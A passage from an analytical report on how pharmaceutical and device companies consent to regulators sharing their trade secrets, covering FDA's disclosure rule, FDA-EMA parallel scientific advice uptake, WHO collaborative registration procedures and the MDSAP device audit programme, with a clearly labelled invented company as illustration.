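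The risk of alerting a suspect is a good reason to delay a notice, but not to withhold one after the foreign government has acted or when nobody suspects the company of anything. The argument about fakes is even weaker, because a manufacturer that knows its own formula still does not know whether FDA has sent it to another government, which is what the companies were asking to be told. FDA could have promised a notice within, say, a year unless it would harm an investigation. FDA did not discuss any option like this in its published reply.

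FDA was more accommodating about the critic's proposal for cases in which an international organisation asked about an alleged health hazard but the government concerned had not. FDA would consult the company and let it deal with the organisation directly, stepping in only if FDA was dissatisfied with the result and found that a hazard existed. FDA thought this would be practical in some cases and did not object to companies making their own arrangements. It did not commit itself to the procedure, but it noted that the rule did not require it to share and that it could refuse an organisation that had no apparent reason for asking.

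### How often FDA shared without consent

Throughout the dispute, FDA reassured companies that sharing without consent was rare. In 1998, it said disclosures under the proposed rule would "almost always" happen only with the consent of the business concerned. In 2000, it said it had had consent for almost all its disclosures to foreign governments so far. It also said disclosures had "generally benefitted the sponsors" because they helped foreign regulators decide on the companies' products.

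Both statements are plausible, but they come from the agency that wanted the rule, and FDA gave no figures for either. It did not say how many files it had shared, how many it had shared without consent, or how often companies had refused. Companies could not easily check, because FDA had declined to notify them when it shared without asking. Lutter and Zorn, who studied FDA's cooperation with the EU for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, similarly found that FDA told the public plenty about the agreements it had made with regulators abroad, but gave "no meaningful information" on how far it had got in carrying them out.

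FDA also relied on these statements to defend the rule. It argued that elaborate procedures for approving recipients were unnecessary because it would nearly always have consent. In 1998 it used the same expectation to certify that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. FDA therefore had some incentive to describe its practice generously, even if it had no wish to mislead anyone.

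The claim that companies generally benefited is weak evidence about disclosures made without their consent. A company usually signs a waiver because it wants the foreign regulator to approve its product, so if nearly every disclosure was made under a waiver, most would have suited the company that signed. FDA presumably made some of the others without a waiver because the company would have objected.

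FDA's web page *Information Disclosure to Foreign Governments* later summarised the 2000 rule as allowing disclosure to international organisations "only with the consent" of whoever had submitted the information. The rule contains no such guarantee, and FDA had expressly refused to give companies a veto. A company that relied on the web page would have wrongly believed it had one.

### The search for blanket consent

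While FDA was finishing the 2000 rule, it was looking for a way to avoid asking companies for consent case by case. Merton Smith, its associate director for international agreements, said so at a public meeting on December 8, 1999, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA May Seek Blanket Consent Of Industry For Release Of Trade Secret Info*. The idea covered both confidential commercial information and trade secrets. The newsletter's summary omits the year, which comes from Public Citizen (2000), a consumer group that raised concerns at the meeting. FDA had announced the meeting that October in *Mutual recognition agreements* (1999).

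The subject of the meeting helps explain why FDA wanted blanket consent, a form of standing consent. The United States and the EU had agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories after a three-year transition, during which each side would judge whether the other's inspectors were good enough. The EU then had 15 member states, and FDA had to assess each separately. FDA (2000) reported in its drug centre's newsletter that, over the 1990s, the number of businesses it had to inspect had risen by about 32%, to 115,000, while the number of inspectors had risen by less than 10%.

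Inspection reports often describe how a factory makes its products, so many contain trade secrets that FDA could not send abroad without express consent. Exchanging reports regularly would have required many consent letters. Smith stressed to the meeting that FDA needed companies' cooperation in sharing trade secrets. Companies generally supported the agreement, but they, consumer groups and journalists worried that FDA's work would become less open to the public. Public Citizen wanted a guarantee that Americans could still obtain inspection reports when European inspectors wrote them.

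FDA does not appear to have obtained blanket consent. The inspection agreement itself stalled. In an overview describing the position in about 2003, the European Commission (2016) noted "little activity" since the transition had ended in November 2001. The Europeans had asked FDA several times for a programme to evaluate the member states and were still waiting. The Commission does not blame companies or their secrets for the delay, so the lack of consent may have had little to do with it.

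Later practice is better evidence. When the two sides took up inspections again, FDA still had to delete trade secrets from its reports before giving them to European regulators, according to an FDA adviser in FDAnews' *FDA Official Sees Progress in FDA-EMA Development of Mutual Reliance Initiative*. EMA had no similar policy. FDA would not have needed to delete the secrets if companies had given it standing consent to share them with those regulators. FDA's waiver templates also still cover only a single application or, for HIV drugs, a single programme.

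In 2012, Congress passed a law that lets FDA share certain trade secrets from drug factory inspections and investigations without the company's consent, once FDA has certified that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. In August 2017, the EU authorities signed a new confidentiality commitment that allowed FDA to send them full inspection reports. FDA still needs a waiver to share the manufacturing secrets in a drug application.

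## From 2004: consent as a condition of joint scientific advice

FDA apparently never obtained the blanket consent it sought in 1999. A few years later, FDA and EMA began requiring consent from companies that wanted parallel scientific advice, in which a company still developing a medicine puts the same questions to both agencies at once. The company must authorise the agencies to exchange all relevant information about the medicine, including trade secrets.

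Companies ask regulators for advice on trial design, such as which patients to enrol, what to measure or what to compare the drug with, because a badly designed trial can waste years. Most companies ask each agency separately, and if the answers conflict, they have to explain one agency's view to the other or run extra studies. *Recent update of the guidance for Parallel EMA/FDA scientific advice* (Vetter, 2017) describes a company that wanted both agencies to accept the design of a further study of how well its medicine, already on the market, worked. The agencies discussed the design with each other and with the company, and harmonised it.

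The agencies held their first formal discussion of this kind in September 2003, about a drug for a rare disease. A year later they published rules for a one-year pilot, *General Principles EMEA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice Meetings Pilot Program* (2004; EMEA was then EMA's abbreviation). The rules favoured important or breakthrough products and generally allowed no more than one meeting a month. They also required companies to authorise the exchange of trade secrets. The programme continued after the pilot and still has this requirement.

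### From one letter to two answers

Under the current rules, EMA and FDA's *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice (Human Medicinal Products)* (2021), the company sends both agencies a single letter naming the product, explaining why a joint discussion would help, and listing its questions and its goals for the meeting. In the letter, the company must also explicitly authorise a "comprehensive exchange of all information relevant to the product", including trade secrets as American law defines them.

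This authorisation is broader than FDA's general waiver template, which a company limits to one application and one stated purpose. A company that asks only about the design of a trial still authorises the agencies to exchange details of its manufacturing process. In return, both agencies promise to keep the information confidential under their existing legal powers. The rules set no end date for the consent and give the company no way to withhold part of the file.

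Suppose Harrow Lane, the invented company with the lung cancer tablet, had asked for joint advice before starting its main trial. It wants to measure how long patients live without their cancer growing, because measuring how long they live would take years longer. Both agencies accept the request, and each sends an email naming a contact person. Harrow Lane then prepares a package of data and detailed questions, and EMA checks that the package is complete.

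About five weeks after that check, the agencies discuss the questions without Harrow Lane. FDA's reviewers can bring up anything relevant in the company's American file, such as a worrying side effect in an early trial. Both agencies then send the company preliminary written comments. About nine weeks after the check, all three parties hold a roughly 90-minute video call, called the trilateral meeting. EMA sends its written advice within ten days of the meeting, and FDA sends its own within 30.

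The two agencies may still disagree. EMA might accept Harrow Lane's measure while FDA insists on knowing how long patients live. The agencies try to converge, but under the rules companies should not expect similar recommendations, or similar decisions when they later apply for approval. Harrow Lane would at least know why the agencies differed, and could use the meeting to propose a trial that satisfied both.

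A company gives its consent before it knows whether it will get a meeting. Either agency can decline, and the company may then ask each of them separately. The agencies can also offer "consultative advice", in which one agency advises the company and a few experts from the other join the discussion of the main points. The rules don't cover what happens to the authorisation if the agencies decline, so they might remain free to compare the company's files even after it goes back to asking them separately. The company could presumably write the letter so that its consent ends if either agency declines, though the agencies might not accept that wording.

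### 37 requests in five years

Staff of the two agencies found 37 requests in their records for 2017 to 2021, as Schneider (2023) reported in *EMA-FDA parallel scientific advice program has 'limited' uptake*. The agencies accepted 26 (70%), but in four of those cases the company withdrew or never sent its package. That left 22 completed procedures, between four and seven a year. Neither agency withdrew from a procedure after both had accepted the request.

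| What happened to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted and completed | 22 |
| Accepted, but the company did not go ahead | 4 |
| Rejected because the product was too early in development | 4 |
| Rejected because the product included a device | 4 |
| Rejected for other reasons | 3 |
| Total | 37 |

The companies that applied too early had, for example, not yet begun the FDA process for getting permission to test a drug in people, so FDA had no file on the product to discuss. The four requests involving devices failed because EMA could not then advise on the device part of a product. That has since changed, and EMA no longer discourages such requests. The agencies described the reasons for the other three rejections only as "more varied or nuanced".

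According to Schneider, 23% of the accepted requests fell into a group that combines rare diseases with digestive, metabolic and genetic ones. Cancer, infections, heart and kidney disease, and neurology each accounted for several requests.

The agencies also timed the seven procedures they had accepted in 2020. They took an average of 13 days to accept a request. Companies then prepared their packages and EMA checked them, which took an average of 67 days and ranged from 47 to 93. In six of the seven cases, the agencies needed an average of 79 more days to reach final advice. The seventh took 105 days because EMA's advice group does not meet in August, which raised the overall average to 83. The whole process, from first letter to final advice, averaged about 163 days, and preparing and checking the package took roughly 40% of that time.

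### The share of all EMA advice

Companies ask EMA for advice far more often than they ask for joint advice. *Updates from EMA on scientific advice* (Gravanis, 2025) shows that EMA started 630 advice procedures in 2017, 634 in 2018, 674 in 2019, 787 in 2020 and 853 in 2021, a total of 3,578. The 22 completed joint procedures equal about 0.6% of that total, and all 37 requests about 1%.

EMA's *Human medicines*, a summary of its work in 2021, counts 690 requests for scientific advice that year, 163 fewer than the chart shows. The chart probably also includes protocol assistance, EMA's name for scientific advice on drugs it has designated as treatments for rare diseases. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 647 ordinary requests and 133 for protocol assistance, a total of 780, which is close to the chart's 792 for that year. Protocol assistance belongs in the comparison because many joint requests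 concern rare diseases.

A bigger problem is that many of the 3,578 procedures could never have become joint ones. Some companies had no plans to sell in the United States, or had already settled the question with FDA. Other products did not qualify because they were too early in development, included a device or were not important enough. A company may also have asked EMA about the same drug several times, whereas a joint procedure normally happens once. The chart also counts procedures by the year they started, while the agencies counted joint requests by the year they arrived.

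These problems make joint advice look less popular than it was among companies that could have used it. But even if only one in ten EMA procedures had been suitable, the completed joint procedures would have made up only 6% of those. The ideal comparison would be with the number of times companies put the same question to FDA and EMA separately, but neither agency appears to publish that figure.

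### The pilot for complex generics

In September 2021, the agencies extended joint advice to complex generics, copies of drugs that are unusually hard to reproduce, such as inhalers that must deliver particles of a certain size. The maker of an ordinary generic can usually show that its tablet releases the same amount of drug into the blood as the original. For a complex generic, showing this may not be enough, and FDA and EMA may want different studies.

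EMA and FDA's *Pilot Program* (2021) requires the same consent as for new drugs. The procedure is slower, with the trilateral meeting about 120 days after the company submits its full package. A generic company's manufacturing process may be most of what it has to protect, because someone else invented the drug.

After nearly two years, the pilot had received two requests, according to Citeline's *Complex Generic Sponsors Not Using US FDA-EMA Parallel Scientific Advice Program*. The total was still two in February 2024, when FDA appealed for more applicants in Ibrahim's *CDER's OGD and EMA's Parallel Scientific Advice Pilot Program for Complex Generics*. Two applicants had completed the process by then, and they wanted clearer procedures and timelines.

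The pilot was still open in mid-2026. EMA's web page *Parallel scientific advice and special development aspects or product types*, updated in May, still lists it. In June, FDA was still inviting requests and planned to continue until the agencies had completed enough meetings to assess the pilot. After almost five years, they apparently still had too few. Neither agency's page gives a newer count.

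### Explanations for the low numbers

Officials have often blamed a lack of awareness for low uptake. The staff who reviewed 2017 to 2021 admitted that neither the agencies nor industry had promoted joint advice widely, and Ibrahim said in an FDA podcast that the generics pilot was new and needed more publicity. This explanation is plausible for a new pilot but less so for a programme that is two decades old, because large drug companies employ specialists in dealing with regulators, and most of them have probably heard of it. RPM Report's *Parallel Advice* described few manufacturers using joint advice in late 2006, when FDA was already wondering whether to end it. In 2009, according to SRA's *Industry drives low uptake for EU-US parallel advice*, EMA's senior medical officer called its future "a never ending debate". Vetter's chart for 2003 to 2016 adds up to roughly 80 joint interactions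 in 14 years, including ad hoc exchanges and meetings that one agency only observed. The agencies have since rewritten the rules twice, held webinars and published a timetable, yet Gravanis was still reporting low numbers in December 2025.

Another common complaint is that joint advice is slow and unpredictable. Citeline's *US FDA And EMA Officials Work To Boost Interest* reported that officials disputed this, citing recent data. The figures for 2020 partly support them. The usual review time of 79 days is only slightly longer than the 70 days EMA normally takes for its own advice. But those figures cover only seven procedures, all of which companies had chosen to start. A company that expected delays because its American and European trials were at different stages would not have started one, so its delay would not appear in the data.

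Timing seems to matter more for generics. In *FDA-EMA Advice Pilot For Complex Generics*, published by In Vivo, industry representatives explained that a company may be able to file in the United States years before it can in Europe. American law can protect the original maker's data for as little as four years, compared with eight in Europe at the time. Some small companies also need income from one market before they can afford to enter the other. The pilot covers only generics going through EMA, while most reach the European market through national regulators.

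EMA charges for scientific advice and FDA doesn't charge for these meetings, so fees might deter a small company from seeking joint advice if it would otherwise go only to FDA. But fees can't explain why a company that is already paying EMA for advice doesn't make it joint, because EMA's fee is the same either way. In 2025 EMA began to require payment in advance, which caused practical problems, according to its *Highlight report from the 15th Industry Stakeholder Platform* (2026). Yet it started slightly more advice procedures that year than in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it started 479, more than in the first half of any of the previous four years, according to *Updates from EMA on scientific advice* (Gravanis, 2026). Beata Stepniewska of the trade association Medicines for Europe told In Vivo that lower fees would not make much difference to the generics pilot either. Stepniewska saw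 a bigger obstacle in the requirement to test a product against the European version of the original drug for EMA and the American version for FDA, which means companies would need a second study even if the agencies' advice matched perfectly.

The exclusion of devices explains four rejections, and perhaps some requests that companies never made. It can't be the main cause of the low numbers, since they stayed low after EMA lifted the restriction, though Citeline noted that companies might still be unsure whether such products were eligible.

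A shortage of places is an even weaker explanation. The original limit of about one meeting a month would have allowed about 60 in five years, and the agencies accepted 26 requests. The current rules still limit numbers but give no figure. Eight of the 11 rejections had nothing to do with capacity, so a shortage can explain at most three. The warning about limited numbers may have deterred some companies from applying, but with so few applicants they had little reason to worry.

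That leaves the possibility that companies do not want the agencies to confer. Vetter listed a "preference to discuss with Agencies separately" among the reasons for low use, alongside lack of awareness, concerns about the process and doubts about how far the agencies would converge. Vetter's slide gives no reason for the preference. Some companies may have had different questions for each agency. Others may have feared that if FDA raised a doubt about a trial, EMA would adopt it, and that companies would then have to satisfy the stricter view on every point.

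More direct evidence about secrecy comes from the generics pilot. Ibrahim reported hearing that potential applicants might hesitate because they could lose a competitive advantage by sharing confidential information. They also worried that conflicting advice could lead to more testing and that the advice would not bind the agencies. Ibrahim called these concerns "misperceptions" and said they might be unfounded, because the two applicants so far had not had such problems and the agencies sign confidentiality agreements and redact sensitive data from public documents.

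This reply is not very reassuring. Two companies are too few to show that leaks are rare, and both were comfortable enough to sign. Redacting public documents keeps secrets from competitors, but it doesn't prevent a leak from the second agency or limit what that agency's reviewers learn. The rules also explicitly allow the agencies to give conflicting, non-binding advice, so companies understand that part correctly.

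Still, no one has shown that secrecy is the main reason. The industry representatives who spoke to In Vivo had many complaints about the generics pilot, and the article reports none about confidentiality. Executives may be reluctant to tell a journalist that they distrust a regulator, but their complaints about filing routes and duplicate studies are specific enough to explain much of the low use on their own. For new drugs, the evidence that companies prefer to keep the agencies apart is mostly one line on Vetter's slide, which gives no number.

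EMA and industry associations surveyed companies in 2026 about joint support from EMA and FDA, and discussed interim results in July. EMA's *Highlight report from the 16th Industry Stakeholder Platform* (2026) describes strong support for collaboration and a wish for more efficiency, transparency and coordination. It doesn't mention consent or break down the reasons companies stay away. EMA planned to finish the analysis and discuss possible changes with FDA.

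### Companies that never appear in the counts

The programme's counts exclude companies that were unwilling to sign. A company has to include the authorisation in the letter that starts the procedure, so one that objects has no reason to send the letter. The agencies could therefore have received 37 requests and no refusals of consent even if many companies had found the condition unacceptable.

Suppose that 400 companies considered joint advice between 2017 and 2021, and 363 decided against it. The agencies would have received 37 requests, and their records would not show whether the other 363 companies objected to the timetable or to sharing their trade secrets.

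The 70% acceptance rate therefore measures how often the agencies agreed to a joint procedure, not how often companies agreed to share. The four companies that dropped out cannot be counted as refusals either, because they should already have authorised sharing. One or two may have reconsidered, but they could equally have run out of money or changed their plans, and the agencies did not publish the companies' reasons.

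The same problem affects reports of satisfaction. The officials who run the programme describe its outcomes as remarkably productive and positive for everyone involved. That may well be true of the 22 companies that finished, which had a product both agencies wanted to discuss and few concerns about sharing its file. A company with a valuable manufacturing secret, or one that knew FDA had serious doubts about its drug, might have had a much worse experience, but would also have been less likely to apply.

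The agencies could learn more by letting companies request a joint meeting before signing the authorisation, then recording how many withdrew when asked to sign. They could also survey companies that had put the same question to each agency separately, asking whether they would have signed. Those companies had a product for both markets and were ready to seek advice on it, so a refusal would be less likely to reflect different filing plans or a lack of interest in the other market.

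## From 2012: consent to share assessments with regulators in poorer countries

Joint scientific advice involves two of the world's best-staffed drug regulators, but about 100 of WHO's 194 member states lack a medicines regulator able to meet even basic requirements, according to a WHO estimate cited in the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020). WHO began adapting its methods in 2012, as new vaccines became more numerous, costly and complex, and launched its first collaborative registration procedure in 2013, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Under these procedures, a regulator with few staff can read the detailed assessment already made by WHO or a better-resourced regulator and use it to reach its own decision.

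Companies have to consent because the full reports contain their confidential information. WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018) explains that published versions normally leave out too much for a regulator to base a decision on.

### Products that WHO has assessed

WHO calls a product that passes its assessment "prequalified". The company still has to get it approved, or "registered", in each country where it plans to sell it. Without a shortcut, every national regulator might review the same data and inspect the same factory.

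WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes a shortcut to national approval. The company submits the dossier that WHO approved to a participating regulator and asks it to use the procedure. The company also sends WHO a signed consent form for each country. If the regulator agrees, WHO gives it access to the assessment, inspection and laboratory reports on a secure website. The regulator, which is still free to reject the product, then has 90 days to decide and another 30 to inform WHO and the company.

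The procedure works only if the product is the same one that WHO assessed, with the same formula, factories, manufacturing process and specifications. To check this, a regulator needs the details that companies most want to protect. If WHO blacked out the formula and the factory, the regulator could read that a version of the tablet was safe but could not tell whether it was the version it was reviewing.

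In the consent form published by WHO (2016), the company lets WHO share its "full" assessment and inspection reports with the regulator and "freely discuss" them. The consent also covers later changes to the product and any action WHO takes after prequalifying it. It has no end date, but it applies to only one product and one country.

Unlike FDA's general template, WHO's form also covers confidential data in the file that belongs to third parties. WHO shares only data that it or the company owns. The company lists any other data in an annex, and WHO needs a separate agreement from each owner to share it. An ingredient supplier can therefore keep its manufacturing process out of the exchange even if the drug company has agreed to share all its own data.

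### What the national regulator promises

Before receiving any reports, the regulator signs WHO's *National regulatory authority participation agreement and undertaking* (2016), promising to treat the information as "strictly confidential and proprietary" and to use it only for registering and overseeing that product. Only officials whom the regulator has named and who have signed their own undertaking can log in to the website. They may show the reports to colleagues who need them for the same purpose and are bound by equally strict promises. If a national law requires disclosure, the regulator must immediately tell WHO and the company and give them a chance to object.

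The company also has some control after the reports have gone out. If it stops using the procedure for a product, the regulator must stop using the information and promptly destroy it. This is stronger than Health Canada's promise to FDA, which does not take effect when a company withdraws. But WHO lets regulators keep archive copies, so a company that withdraws cannot be sure that the regulator no longer holds details of its manufacturing process.

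Unusually for a confidentiality agreement, this one also commits the regulator to decide within 90 calendar days, not counting time the company spends answering questions. The regulator must then tell WHO about any departure from WHO's conclusions and give its reasons. A company that signs an FDA waiver gets no such promise from the foreign authority.

Enforcement is weaker. If WHO and the regulator cannot settle a dispute, it goes to arbitration, but the company is not a party to their agreement, so it would probably have to persuade WHO to bring a case. WHO also keeps its legal immunities, which would make it hard for the company to sue WHO over a leak.

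### Products that another regulator has approved

WHO later added a procedure for products that a well-resourced regulator, such as EMA, has already assessed. WHO calls such regulators "stringent regulatory authorities". The assessment reports belong to the regulator that wrote them, so the company cannot release them on its own. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities* requires both the company and that regulator to agree to share the reports.

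WHO's 2018 rules include a model letter for each agreement. In one, the company authorises the regulator to share its information with named contacts at the receiving authority and at WHO, "without deleting confidential, commercial or financial, or trade secret information". The company also promises to hold the regulator harmless. Much of this wording closely resembles FDA's template. In the other letter, the company asks the regulator for permission to pass on the regulator's own reports. Companies and regulators can change the wording of the consent if both agree.

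EMA has made its part of the process fairly easy. Under the arrangements WHO described in 2018, EMA normally issued a statement of no objection within ten days if the company named each receiving regulator. Anyone passing on the reports had to remove personal information first. According to EMA's *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance*, companies may share EMA's full final assessment and inspection reports for any medicine authorised through the EU's central procedure. EMA gets involved only when the company asks.

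Suppose the EU has approved ostrelinib, a fictional lung cancer tablet made by Harrow Lane, and Harrow Lane wants to sell it in Zambia and Kenya. The company authorises EMA to share its information with both countries' regulators and asks EMA for permission to use its reports. It signs a confidentiality agreement with WHO, then writes a summary of the tablet's ingredients, factories and specifications, which EMA checks against its own file. WHO puts the summary and the reports on its website for the Zambian and Kenyan officials. Each country can get the reports only if EMA agrees to share them and Harrow Lane names that country in its authorisation.

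WHO also tried to reduce how much companies had to reveal. The maker of a new medicine normally submits summaries of its patient trials and animal tests and provides the full reports only if a regulator asks. WHO said this would limit the unnecessary spread of sensitive information and make the procedure more acceptable to manufacturers. For generics, regulators normally need only the "open" part of an ingredient supplier's file, so the supplier can keep the rest confidential.

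| | Products WHO has prequalified | Products another regulator has approved |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to release the main reports | The company | The company and the regulator that wrote them |
| What the company's consent covers | One product in one country | One product and the regulators named in the letter |
| Who passes on the reports | WHO | WHO or the company |
| Time allowed for a decision | 90 calendar days | 90 working days (calendar days in the 2018 rules) |
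| National regulators taking part, December 2025 | 69 | 68 |
| Medicines and vaccines registered in 2025 | 115 | 41 |

The Caribbean Community, a regional body of 15 member states, also takes part in both procedures.

### Registrations and decision times

WHO reported that the collaborative procedures had produced 1,712 registrations by the end of 2025, 198 of them that year. Each registration covers one product in one country, so a single medicine can account for many. Besides the medicines and vaccines in the table, the 2025 figure includes 38 registrations of diagnostic tests and four of products that control disease-carrying insects, such as treated bed nets.

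WHO also publishes the share of products that regulators register within the 90-day target. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025), a presentation by a WHO technical officer, adds median times for products that another regulator had approved.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequalified products registered within 90 days | 58% | 69% | 53% |
| Regulator-approved products registered within 90 days | 35% | 46% | 67% |
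| Median time for regulator-approved products, in working days | 131 | 121 | 111 (to October) |

The last two figures for 2025 probably measure different periods. The median includes time the company spends preparing answers, while the 90-day target probably covers only the regulator's time. That would explain how two-thirds of products could meet the target even though the median was 111 working days, or about five months. The median is more useful for a company planning a launch.

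PrEPWatch's *Product Registration 101* (2023) describes a sexual and reproductive health product that FHI 360, a non-profit, took through the procedure for prequalified products. Approval came an average of 128 days after submission, with a range of 67 to 212, compared with the 90-day target. These figures cover one product and probably include some time that the target leaves out, so they do not show that regulators routinely missed it.

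The procedure may still be much faster than a regulator's usual one. Roldão Santos cites a finding that most national regulators reported registering products about 180 days sooner with it. But this relies on the regulators' own reports, and companies choose which products and countries to put through the procedure. They may choose products that would have had an easier review anyway. A better test would compare similar products registered under each procedure in the same country, but WHO's published figures do not include such a comparison.

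WHO often cites the recent example of lenacapavir, a drug from the American company Gilead for preventing HIV infection. Zambia approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. By the end of the year, Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania had also approved it. Gilead had planned to use the procedure in 11 African countries.

Those times cover only the last stage. EMA, WHO and Gilead had started planning in 2024, and EMA spent much of 2025 assessing the drug under a European scheme for medicines intended for use outside the EU. Experts from the countries concerned can take part in that assessment, so some regulators may have already been familiar with the evidence when their 12 or 18 days began. South Africa received its own application in March and approved the drug at the end of October, days before Zambia. Sharing probably helped Zambia mainly by saving it from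 repeating months of work, rather than by getting the drug to its patients much earlier than South Africa's.

### The call for unredacted reports

FDA asked the National Academies to study how regulators could rely more on each other's work. In the resulting report, released in November 2019 but dated 2020, the expert committee wanted regulators to be able to share their reports in "essentially unredacted form", removing only personal information. It was especially concerned about regulators with few resources. The committee asked Congress to consider whether to let FDA share complete inspection reports.

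The committee also asked companies to encourage regulators to share "less redacted or, better, unredacted reports" with trusted partners. Where regulators had no confidentiality arrangement, it suggested that companies could explicitly allow them to share full assessments of particular products with particular authorities. Such permission is effectively a waiver, but FDA would also require a confidentiality commitment.

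Pharmaceutical Executive's *Expert Panel Promotes Global Information Sharing* (2019), a trade-press article, said the request covered rejection letters as well as inspection reports. The committee hoped that companies would change their minds as they had about registering clinical trials publicly, which many first resisted and later treated as routine. The comparison is not very close, because a public trial register reveals that a trial exists and how the company designed it, whereas an unredacted inspection report may reveal how to make the product.

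In *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World With Increased Recognition and Reliance*, a summary of the report for doctors, Gostin, Wood and Cuff (2020) suggested that companies could reduce redactions by "waiving unnecessarily broad definitions of trade secrets". Companies would concede less this way than by releasing everything. For example, a company might agree that a factory's name was not a secret but still withhold the temperature at which it purified an antibody.

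None of these requests binds a company, and the committee had little data on how much difference they would make. It based its advice on written comments, published work, and meetings with regulators, companies and patient groups. It acknowledged that the effects of reliance between regulators had rarely been measured, and recommended that future agreements include such measurements.

### FDA's redactions and companies' fears

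In August 2022, four former senior FDA officials, including Lumpkin and Hamburg, made a sharper criticism in *Science*. *Transparency practices at the FDA* argued that FDA's secrecy had left it unable to help poorer countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wrote that FDA had confidentiality arrangements with only a few regulators, had concentrated on countries that could offer useful information in return, and classified too much manufacturing data as trade secrets. FDA did send some documents to WHO, but it removed so much from them that regulators with few resources found them difficult or impossible to rely on.

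For comparison, the article described how EMA and WHO had shared their COVID-19 vaccine assessments with African regulators as the assessments progressed. By March 2022, African countries had issued 277 initial authorisations for vaccines on WHO's emergency list, and had based the vast majority on EMA's decisions. This is good evidence that regulators used the European reports, but weaker evidence that FDA's secrecy delayed anyone, because a country that already had EMA's assessment of a vaccine might have gained little from a second one. FDA's reports would have mattered most for products or factories that only FDA had examined. The article suggested there may have been some, but named none.

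The authors had all helped to run FDA, so they knew its practices well. Their article cites the National Academies report in support, but the two are not wholly independent, because Lumpkin had also served on the report's committee.

They wanted FDA to share its reports on pandemic products with any regulator that asked, to accept other countries' promises of confidentiality more quickly, and to redact only personal information and trade secrets as the law narrowly defines them. They did not propose asking companies for waivers, although a waiver could also let FDA share secret manufacturing processes.

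It is also unclear how much of the redaction resulted from missing consent. The article did not report how many companies had signed FDA's standing authorisation for HIV drugs, or whether documents covered by a signed authorisation were still redacted. If they were, more consent from companies would not fix the problem.

The companies' side of the argument is harder to document. The objection to FDA's 2000 rule cited weak intellectual property protection in poorer countries, but the evidence since then has been mostly indirect. For example, WHO decided to ask for shorter dossiers so that manufacturers would find its procedure more acceptable. The companies' concern is reasonable, because some participating countries, including Bangladesh and South Africa, have their own generic drug makers, which might use a leaked manufacturing process.

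The regulators that most need complete reports may also be the least able to show that they can protect them. This is an obstacle under the 2012 American law, which lets FDA share inspection secrets without consent only after certifying that the foreign regulator can protect them. WHO's approach is less demanding. It gives named officials access to a website for one product at a time and relies on their regulator's written assurance that it has adequate safeguards. Companies have accepted these terms often enough to produce 1,712 registrations, which suggests that weak legal protection does not always prevent consent. The registrations are weak evidence of what companies with more valuable secrets would accept, because those companies may have stayed away.

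FDA does not take part in WHO's procedure for regulator-approved products, according to the list Roldão Santos gave in November 2025. The participants were EMA and the regulators of Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Any stringent authority that can share its reports may join. FDA's confidentiality rules may explain its absence, but they don't explain why Canada and Japan were missing too.

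### Refusals and partial consent

There is no well-documented case of a company refusing consent under either WHO procedure. As with joint scientific advice, this is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because a company that objects can apply to the national regulator in the ordinary way instead. National regulators can also decline to use the procedure for a product, so an abandoned request would not show that the company had objected. WHO's performance indicators for 2025 cover the number of registrations, the countries taking part and the speed of decisions, but not refusals, redactions or leaks.

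The rules let a company consent for one country and not its neighbour, or for one product and not another, but partial consent is harder to identify in practice. Gilead was selective in this way when it chose 11 countries for lenacapavir, but a company may leave out a country because it has no plans to sell there or has already applied separately. WHO's account contains no indication that Gilead distrusted the regulators it left out.

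Redactions should be better documented. Under the 2018 rules, if anyone hides data in an assessment or inspection report, the receiving regulator must be told what kind of data is missing and how much. WHO could collect these notices and publish how often data is redacted and whether the company or the original regulator asked for it. Lumpkin and colleagues proposed annual reports on how many requests foreign regulators made to FDA and how many it fulfilled. Those reports would be more useful if they also recorded how often FDA asked companies for waivers and how the companies replied.

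## From 2014: consent by joining a shared device audit programme

WHO's procedures require a signed consent for each product and each country. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one private auditor inspects a manufacturer, and the regulators of five countries can all use the report. The manufacturer agrees to this sharing when it hires the auditor, so it doesn't have to sign separate forms.

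The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, began planning the programme in 2012, and a three-year pilot started in January 2014. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the full members as Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU, Singapore, the United Kingdom and WHO's programme for diagnostic tests are official observers. Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan are affiliates, which use the programme's audit reports but do not help run it. Malaysia became an affiliate on 16 September 2025, according to the Medical Device Authority's *Recognition of the MDA as an Affiliate Member of the MDSAP*, though FDA's list omits it.

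### How an audit works

The auditor examines how a company designs, makes and checks its devices and how it handles complaints. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the auditor applies an international standard, ISO 13485, and the rules of each member country where the company sells. Audits follow a three-year cycle, with a full audit in the first year and a partial one in each of the next two. The company chooses and pays the auditing firm but cannot veto the individual auditors the firm sends. Regulators assess the firms every year and sit in on some audits.

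The auditor grades each failing from 1 to 5. The company has 15 days to send a plan for dealing with the failings, and must show within 30 days of the audit that it has acted on any graded 4 or 5. The regulators normally receive the full set of papers within 45 days. If the auditor finds a grade 5 failing, more than two grade 4s, fraud or a threat to public health, it must tell the regulators within five working days.

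### The clause in the auditor's contract

Consent to sharing comes from a rule for auditors. IMDRF's *Requirements for Medical Device Auditing Organizations for Regulatory Authority Recognition* (2016) requires each private auditor to have "legally enforceable arrangements" with its clients. These must let regulators share all audit records with other regulators, provided that the governments have a formal confidentiality agreement covering trade secrets.

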